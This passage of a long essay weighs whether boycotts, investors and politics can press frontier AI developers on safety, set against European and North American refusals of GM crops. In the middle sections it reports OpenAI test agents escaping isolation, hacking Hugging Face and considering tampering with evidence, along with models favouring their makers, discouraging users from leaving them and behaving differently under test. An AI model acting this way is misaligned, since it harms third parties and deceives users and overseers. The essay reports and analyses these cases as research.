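The other two companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, ranked between Meta and xAI. No company did better than C− on existential safety.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey it sends to companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that more than half of the companies now answered it, whereas hardly any were interested at first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) puts the number at five of nine. But participation has not grown since the previous edition, published in December 2025, when five of eight took part (Fortune, 2025). Answering a survey is also a much smaller step than changing how a model is trained.

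Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is a better sign, because the reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute itself notes that five companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so Meta might have done the same work without any grades.

The Index has other limits as a guide for buyers. The experts rely largely on what companies publish, so a company can improve its grade by writing better documents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Several panel members are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. A careful business can do this, but a careless or malicious user can leave the controls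 out.

### Marcus's boycott and MIRI's petition

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called for a boycott of generative AI on 9 September 2026. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had just written on X that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus does not expect extinction, but he worries about engineered diseases, wars started by disinformation, and attacks on infrastructure. He thinks current models are too unreliable for the power people are giving them.

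He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust to follow instructions consistently. They could resume once they had made their models reliable or switched to a different technology. He answers the objection that China would carry on by saying that the United States should make a deal with it.

This boycott is far harder to carry out than QuitGPT's. It covers every product built on a language model, so supporters cannot switch to a rival, and many people need these products for work. No company could meet the demand without giving up most of its business. Marcus described a boycott as a last resort if the government failed to act, but he also wrote that the time for one had come. No developer has since stopped building language models.

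The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone, launched the petition *Do not accept* in November 2026 with the creative agency Don't Panic. The website presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that the public never agreed to, and asks people to sign in protest. Although the name suggests a boycott, the petition does not ask people to give up ChatGPT or anything else.

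According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI also planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. rcc doubted that the film would persuade newcomers, since it doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would be dangerous. Another user thought this mattered less because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. A petition can reach more people than a boycott because signers don't have to give anything up, but for the same reason a company learns little from a signature about what the signer would give up.

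### What users did after OpenAI's agents misbehaved

Judging by the summer of 2026, danger alone does not seem to drive customers away. During an OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and the internet set up their own message board. Around 700 of them then took part in hacking Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, and ran their own code on the company's machines. One in five showed an interest in tampering with the evidence. According to *Do not accept*, Reuters reported these findings on 26 August. In September the public learned that an OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government health portal in June.

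People did not stop using OpenAI's products in noticeable numbers. At its developer conference on 29 September, the company said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with roughly 900 million for ChatGPT early in the year. The newer figure may include people who use only OpenAI's other products, and it came too soon after the Australian news to show much of a reaction. But it makes a mass departure in the month after the Hugging Face report unlikely.

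The effect on revenue is less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly what it had been two months earlier. Some customers may have left because of the incidents, but Anthropic and Google also released strong new models during those weeks, and OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled. No large business customer seems to have announced cancelling a contract over the agents' behaviour.

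In the Pentagon boycott, by contrast, a contract clause had led people to delete ChatGPT within hours. That dispute involved a president, gave each political side a villain, and had an obvious alternative in Claude. The agents, however, had attacked a company that most ChatGPT users had never heard of, and the chatbot on their phones worked as well as before. The consequences were political and legal instead. Australia's prime minister called the health portal breach "completely unacceptable", and by late November AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.

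### Whether buyers can judge safety

Safety is a credence quality, meaning one that consumers can't verify even after using the product, and it is unusually hard to check. A ChatGPT user who wants to know whether OpenAI tested a model properly has to trust OpenAI's account of tests the user can't repeat, whereas a reader who wonders whether a person wrote a novel can at least ask the author. Even developers can't be entirely sure a model is safe, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

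Developers' own documents do not help buyers much. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared the websites of Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none of the companies named a staff or board member accountable for irresponsible behaviour by its chatbot. The paper also counted 391 uses of words such as "safety", "privacy" and "oversight" in about 98,000 words of technical reports from three of the companies, which is 0.4%, not the 0.004% it reports. DeepSeek's report used "safety" once. Counting words is a crude method, since a company could write about safety at length and do nothing, but a buyer looking for an account of responsible training in these reports would have found very little.

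Many people would now put the question to a chatbot, which may go easy on the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026) tested for this bias in *Corporate Loyalty*. They had 21 models from seven developers discuss 206 negative news stories about those developers, using 25 differently worded prompts. The stories came mostly from the New York Times and links on the technology forum Hacker News. They then scored how favourable each answer was to the company concerned.

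Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below 1 in 100,000. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. xAI scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model is always favourable to its maker and always unfavourable to everyone else. They think this score understates the bias, because a model anywhere near 1 would be too obviously biased for anyone to use.

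Some of the answers discouraged users from boycotting or leaving the chatbot's own developer. Given a blog post about an OpenAI model that had invented grades for medical applicants, GPT-5.5 responded, "Do not boycott, blame, or materially reduce your use of OpenAI because of this." Claude Opus 4.7 told someone who had read about a month-long wait for Anthropic's customer support to keep their subscription. The researchers chose these examples for being extreme, so typical answers are milder. The researchers also could not tell whether the companies had intended the bias. Someone deciding whether to stop using a developer's products would still do better to ask a rival's chatbot, or at least to ask two chatbots.

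Independent tests can show buyers some of what they cannot see for themselves. According to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), a new tracker reported large differences in December 2026 in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. A company choosing an agent to handle its email has an obvious reason to use this information, because the company itself would suffer if the agent leaked its secrets.

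Buyers have much less reason to act on information about catastrophic risks. If a safer model makes a pandemic slightly less likely, everyone benefits, including people who bought a more dangerous one. Better grading doesn't solve this problem, because a buyer could understand the grades perfectly and still choose the cheaper or more capable model.

### Businesses, insurers and investors

Frontier developers get much of their revenue from businesses. Businesses supplied about 40% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, who expected the share to approach half by the end of the year. At Anthropic they supplied about 80% in late 2025. At the 40% and 80% shares, if consumers cut their spending by a tenth, OpenAI would lose about 6% of its revenue and Anthropic about 2%.

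Large customers have more power than individuals. They can ask to see test results and write incident-reporting requirements into their contracts. But they will mostly ask for what protects them, such as confidentiality and reliable service, and some want fewer restrictions. The most forceful demand any customer has made of a frontier developer came from the Pentagon, which wanted Anthropic to remove limits on the use of Claude.

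Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large ones, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, instead began to offer cover for AI agents that pass an audit. Many businesses would refuse to buy an untested agent if they could not insure it. This pressure could work well for frequent, moderate losses, such as those caused by an agent that gives customers wrong refunds. It is less promising for catastrophes, because insurers have few past cases to help them set a price and no policy could cover the damage.

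Investors are the other group that might care about a developer's reputation. Axios suggested in April that AI companies might regret ignoring public hostility once they had to report quarterly growth to shareholders. Anthropic's public share sale on 19 November tested this, coming a day after the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticising the risks the company was taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the most in any such sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

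Investors were not put off, although a statement published the day before could hardly have changed a sale that had taken months to prepare. Being listed may still make Anthropic more sensitive to criticism. In King's study of older boycotts, the average target's shares did 0.46% worse than expected when a boycott began. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that would be $6.9 billion. This would be a paper loss for shareholders, and nobody knows whether King's average applies to AI companies, but it is over 100 times the $48 million a year that OpenAI may have lost from 200,000 cancelled subscriptions.

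The sale also shows why developers can withstand a loss of customers. By a rough estimate, Claude's consumer subscriptions were bringing in money at a rate of $1.7 billion a year in the spring, and Anthropic raised almost 50 times that amount in one day.

### Where the boycotters go

People who leave one developer may choose a less careful one. Someone who gave up Claude in protest at its C+ and moved to Grok would be rewarding a company that got an F. Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, have privacy advantages and appeal to people who distrust large companies, but they did worst in the tests Whitehead describes. A boycott can avoid this problem by recommending a safer product or, like Marcus, by asking people to use none. A boycott of all AI products is limited to people who can manage without them.

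Individuals may also reasonably feel that their refusal is pointless, since a $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, or about one part in 200 million of OpenAI's revenue. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, treats this as a collective action problem, in which people need to act together but each has little reason to act alone. Cecile, a programmer who considers AI very dangerous, argues that the public can't boycott it out of existence, though trying may help.

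That is probably right about stopping AI, though it does not rule out smaller goals, such as the contract amendment the ChatGPT boycott helped bring about. Tens of millions of people vote even though one voter, like one boycotter, is unlikely to change the outcome. But voting takes less effort than giving up a useful product for a year.

### The route through politics

Polls suggest that AI safety has more support among voters than boycotts have among customers. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Voters can support a law without knowing which developer skipped which test, because a regulator would have the power to find out. They also don't have to give up a tool they need at work, since a law would bind every company.

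Local opposition has already hindered developers. Opponents blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to a CNBC figure cited by Axios. In April 2026, voters in a Missouri city removed half of their city council over a $6 billion data centre, which was then abandoned. Frontier developers need data centres to train and run their models, so this may be the most expensive form of public resistance to AI so far. However, much of the opposition concerns electricity bills and the local environment. Blocking data centres might slow AI development, but it does not make developers test their models better.

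Organisers of QuitGPT also moved into electoral politics. Their campaign, Bleeding the Future, asked politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, the political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The campaign says more than 50 organisations joined. It also repeats accusations against the fund, including The Midas Project's claim that the fund ran a fake social media account to make AI's critics look violent.

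In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to the newsletter Transformer, AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, but candidates backed by the industry's funds did poorly and those backed by safety groups did well. Candidates who talked about AI mostly talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots, and the Democrats had many other reasons to win, so the result was not a vote on frontier safety. A new majority can still pass safety rules that few people specifically voted for.

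Developers have begun to ask for rules as well. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. In November Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block risky training, though not a general pause. Pressure from staff may explain these calls better than public backlash does. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Employees know about tests and near misses that customers never hear of, and a developer can replace a lost subscriber far more easily than a senior researcher. The companies may also have been alarmed by their own models' behavior, or have wanted rules that would hold back competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of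 wanting such rules for that reason.

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models. One would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would force developers to change how they test and release their models. That is the fifth step on the scale of concessions, and no boycott of a frontier developer has reached it. None of the proposals had become law, and Trump, whose signature they would need, had said two weeks earlier that he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

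## Genetically modified food: when buyers' refusal stopped products being developed

Buyers' refusal helped to make Monsanto, an American seed and herbicide company, abandon two genetically modified (GM) crops. No boycott has yet made a frontier AI developer abandon a model. Scientists make GM crops by adding or changing genes in the laboratory. The main GM crops of the 1990s resisted insects or survived a weedkiller, which helped farmers but gave shoppers little reason to want them.

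### How European supermarkets removed GM ingredients

Shipments of American soybeans and maize to Europe mixed GM and ordinary grain, so people could eat GM ingredients without choosing to. In March 1998 the British supermarket chain Iceland announced it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food by 1 May. Iceland's head at the time later called this a personal decision, made in the belief that GM food was being "foisted on consumers" (GMWatch, *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding"*).

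Bigger chains followed a year later. Marks & Spencer announced a ban on 16 March 1999 and Sainsbury's did the same the next day, according to Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999). They also joined retailers from five other countries in a consortium to find non-GM supplies. The Independent's *Tesco isolated over policy on GM foods* reported that Tesco, the largest British chain, was then the only one with no plans to phase out GM ingredients. Tesco and the food manufacturer Unilever soon gave in too.

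Objections from a minority of customers were enough to make supermarkets remove GM food. Tesco acted after a survey found that one in four shoppers wanted GM products off the shelves, according to Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM*. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the ban, but those who had done so turned out to be a rather small percentage, The Conversation reports. Even fewer actively wanted GM food, so the shops risked little by removing it. Only about 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained GM soya or maize, according to The Independent.

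The refusal then spread to the shops' suppliers. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm inputs under pressure from the European food industry*, report that the largest Dutch retailers asked their own-brand suppliers in mid-1999 to label any GM ingredient. Most suppliers changed their recipes instead. French chains extended their non-GM policy to the Spanish supermarkets they owned, and German retailers indicated they would not buy GM maize from French farmers. Some farmers outside the European Union (EU) also avoided GM crops because European buyers might refuse the harvest, according to Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption*.

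The pressure was weaker on animal feed, which uses most of the soya and maize. Such large quantities were harder to replace, and shoppers couldn't tell what a chicken had been fed. By about 2000, non-GM feed was established mainly in Britain and France, while Spanish farmers still grew GM maize for animals.

### The NewLeaf potato

Monsanto launched the NewLeaf potato in North America in 1995. It contained a gene from a microorganism that made the plant produce a toxin against the Colorado potato beetle, so farmers needed less insecticide. A later version, NewLeaf Plus, saved them $141 an acre in Idaho and $164 in the Columbia Basin, according to Toevs, Guenthner and colleagues.

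The companies that bought the potatoes rejected them within a few months of one another. Houchin (1999) reported in *Big processors abandon GM potatoes* that the Canadian processor McCain had told suppliers it would not use GM crops, and that Burger King would not use GM ingredients. In 2000 McDonald's, its supplier Simplot and the crisp maker Frito-Lay dropped NewLeaf potatoes, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by IATP, an American farm policy institute. McCain said it had no problem with the technology, and the Journal reported that most food executives thought it was safe, but the companies were responding to what they thought their customers would accept.

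In March 2001 Monsanto confirmed that it would stop selling seed for NewLeaf, its genetically modified potato (Kilman, 2001, *Monsanto's Genetically Modified Potatoes Find Slim Market, Despite Repelling Bugs*). Farmers had planted 45,000 acres of it in 1999, but by 2002 they planted none. Monsanto said only that it was concentrating on four major crops (Reschke, 2001). Dave Hammond, a former manager at its potato subsidiary, said farmers "weren't buying it because their customers wouldn't buy it", according to CropChoice.

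Kilman also mentions a glut of potatoes and the higher price of the seed. Both must have made NewLeaf harder to sell, but plantings collapsed just after the big buyers refused it, so their refusal is the best explanation. Refusing was also easy because the savings were small. If each of those 45,000 acres had saved a farmer $141 to $164, the total would have been $6–7 million a year, which is very little for a fast-food chain compared with the risk of a campaign about its chips.

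According to Fortune (2016), Simplot later developed its own GM potato, which could cut pesticide spraying by 25 to 45%, but McDonald's rejected that one too.

### Herbicide-tolerant wheat

Monsanto's Roundup Ready wheat never reached shops, and consumers had no chance to boycott it. The wheat could survive Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Monsanto had applied for approval in the United States and Canada.

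Wheat buyers in Europe, Japan and elsewhere told North American farmers that they would not buy GM wheat, according to CropChoice. Many of these farmers already grew other GM crops, but they exported much of their wheat and feared losing those markets. By July 2003, some Canadian farm groups wanted to block approval of GM wheat until foreign buyers accepted it, the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service reported. The Canadian Wheat Board, the only body that could market western Canada's wheat, led the opposition.

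On 10 May 2004 Monsanto announced that it was deferring Roundup Ready wheat until other GM wheat traits were ready, which it expected to take four to eight years. It also stopped breeding and field research on the wheat. By 18 June it had withdrawn its applications for approval, according to U.S. Wheat Associates' *Monsanto Withdraws Roundup Ready Wheat Regulatory Submissions* (2004).

Monsanto called this a business decision and noted that farmers were planting nearly 25% less spring wheat than in 1997, according to The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004). The shrinking market was a real reason to spend less, but farmers' fear of losing exports probably mattered more. Monsanto had kept developing the wheat during that decline, and it also mentioned extensive consultation with the wheat industry in its announcement. The Canadian Wheat Board said in SeedQuest's *Canadian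 Wheat Board says Monsanto makes "right decision" to defer Roundup Ready* (2004) that farmers "overwhelmingly opposed" a crop that threatened their premium markets.

It is unclear how much Monsanto had spent on GM wheat when it stopped developing the crop in 2004. Mail & Guardian's *Monsanto climbdown on GM wheat* (2004) says the company had spent seven years and hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Down To Earth's *Rounded up* puts its investment in wheat at about $5 million in 2003–04, around 1% of its research budget. At that rate, seven years would have cost only $35 million, so either Monsanto had spent far more in earlier years or the larger figure is too high. Either way, stopping in 2004 saved little money, so lost markets are a likelier motive than research costs.

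Some of the world's largest firms also cut their investment in agriculture or sold their agricultural divisions in the late 1990s, according to the publisher's description of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that protest weakened the position of managers who favoured biotechnology and made investment seem riskier. Some firms then moved investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany, though part of the work may have moved abroad instead of ending.

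### Why the refusal spread

The sociologist Rachel Schurman argues that the structure of the food industry was a primary reason for the campaign's success in western Europe. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, counts an industry's culture as part of that structure, along with its economics and organisation. Mohorčich summarises the fuller explanation that she later developed with the political scientist William Munro:

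- After twenty years of mergers, a few supermarket chains bought so much food that suppliers had to follow their decisions.
- These chains competed fiercely, often on quality, so none wanted to be the last one selling GM food. Their own-brand products made them more exposed, because shoppers would blame the shop for anything wrong with its own label.
- They could already buy non-GM ingredients from other suppliers, and they had come to see American biotechnology firms as arrogant.
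- Food scandals had made shoppers distrustful. In March 1996 the British government's announcement about mad cow disease damaged confidence in official assurances about food.

In the United States too, the campaign could succeed where buyers were powerful enough to refuse a crop. Schurman and Munro (2009) found in *Targeting capital* that the American movement had a negligible impact, while the British one effectively closed its country's market. Yet the two crops Monsanto abandoned, potatoes and wheat, were both North American. American supermarkets had less power over their suppliers than European ones, but a few fast-food chains and processors dominated potato buying, and wheat farmers depended on foreign customers.

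A competing explanation is that regulation did more than the shops to hold back GM food. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were already objecting to new GM crops or asking for more data, and by 1998 the EU's approval system had stalled. France then pushed for a formal suspension. This resistance began before most of the supermarkets acted, and it can explain why European farmers still grow almost no GM crops.

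Regulation does not explain so well why products disappeared from sale. The GM soya and maize that the supermarkets removed already had EU safety approval, and NewLeaf was legal in North America throughout. The wheat is harder to judge, because Europe was approving no new GM crops and might have kept it out even if millers had wanted it. Regulators and retailers were also responding to the same public. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

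### What labels did

Labelling in Europe discouraged companies from using GM ingredients before shoppers had much chance to react to the labels. The food industry began labelling products voluntarily in 1998, and the EU then set common rules. According to Levidow and Bijman, companies kept GM ingredients out of their own brands to avoid having to print the label.

Some shoppers seem to have been willing to accept GM food. Sainsbury's sold a clearly labelled GM tomato paste that cost about 18% less than the ordinary kind and drew no public criticism. The chain dropped it in 1999 only because it was removing GM ingredients from all its own-brand food.

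In Vermont, by contrast, labels appeared on familiar products that stayed on sale. From 1 July 2016 the state required food companies to print "produced with genetic engineering" or a similar phrase. A federal law overrode the rule on 27 July, but the labels remained on many packets for months. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) used answers from 7,871 people to compare how attitudes changed in Vermont and in the rest of the country. People answered on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most negative.

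| Survey | Vermont: opposition | Rest of the US: concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 (after labelling) | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 (after labelling) | 3.72 | 3.19 |

On average, opposition fell by 0.24 points in Vermont and rose by 0.04 elsewhere, a difference of 0.28 points, or a reduction of about 7%. Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure of 19% comes from a model that allows Vermont to have its own trend, and opposition there had been rising before the labels. They also divided the estimated fall, 0.594, by the level after labelling. Dividing it by the level their model implies without labels would give 16%.

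The study is better evidence that labels caused no alarm than that they reassured people. By March 2017, opposition in Vermont and concern elsewhere were both almost back to their levels of three years earlier. Much of the measured fall depends on the unusually high figure in March 2016. The two groups also answered different questions, one about supporting GM food and the other about its health risks, which is a problem if the two attitudes change differently over time. Neither question measured what people bought.

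In an article by Wallheimer for Purdue University, Lusk suggested that shoppers who see the label on a brand they trust may conclude that genetically modified ingredients are fine. European shoppers seldom saw the label on trusted brands, because those brands had removed the ingredients.

### Safety and consent

The strongest objection to the refusal is that it went against the scientific evidence. Regulators had approved the ingredients, and many of the companies that stopped using them thought they were safe. Janet Bainbridge, who chaired the British government's advisory committee on novel foods, told MPs that the public needed GM foods and that a moratorium would achieve nothing. Potato growers lost a way to spray less insecticide. Poor countries that exported food to Europe also had reason to avoid GM crops, whether or not those crops would have helped their own farmers.

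Opponents could reply that a safety assessment doesn't settle who should decide what people eat. Companies had introduced GM ingredients without asking shoppers, and the mixed grain shipments made those ingredients hard to avoid. Critics also disliked seed patents and the power they gave a few large firms. Levidow and Bijman write that shoppers were in effect "voting" with their purchases because they had no clear democratic way to decide on a contested technology.

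This reply is a good argument for labels and for keeping non-GM food on sale, but a weaker one for removing GM food. Tesco said that the great majority of its customers wanted choice, yet people who had been happy to buy the cheaper tomato paste lost that option. The reply also doesn't address the scientific point. Buyers may refuse a product for reasons unrelated to safety, in which case their refusal isn't evidence that the product is dangerous.

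### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some markets for AI-made work resemble the European food trade, in that a few shops and publishers stand between makers and audiences, and human artists offer a substitute for AI-generated pictures. Frontier developers, however, sell directly to more than a billion people and to many businesses, so no small group of buyers has the power over them that supermarkets had over food suppliers. A business that rejects one frontier model will also usually choose another, which may carry the same risks, whereas buyers who rejected genetically modified potatoes could switch to unmodified ones.

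Both GM ingredients and AI use can be hard to trace in a product. Laboratories can find modified genes in soya flour but not in highly refined oil, so some retailers relied on records from the farm onwards. Publishers and film distributors similarly rely on contracts when they cannot detect AI in the finished work. A company can easily record which AI model it uses, but records of whether the developer tested that model properly are much harder to get. Food buyers did not need comparable records, because they were refusing every GM potato, however carefully Monsanto had tested it.

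The GM crops that survived may be the best guide to AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2000 that food companies dropped NewLeaf potatoes largely because they were the easiest GM crop to remove, since most potatoes were still conventional. The same companies found GM soybeans far harder to reject because they already made up half of the American soybean crop and went into many more foods. Chatbots and coding assistants are now more like the soybeans. Buyers would have a better chance of stopping an AI product that few people depend on yet, as they did with the wheat.
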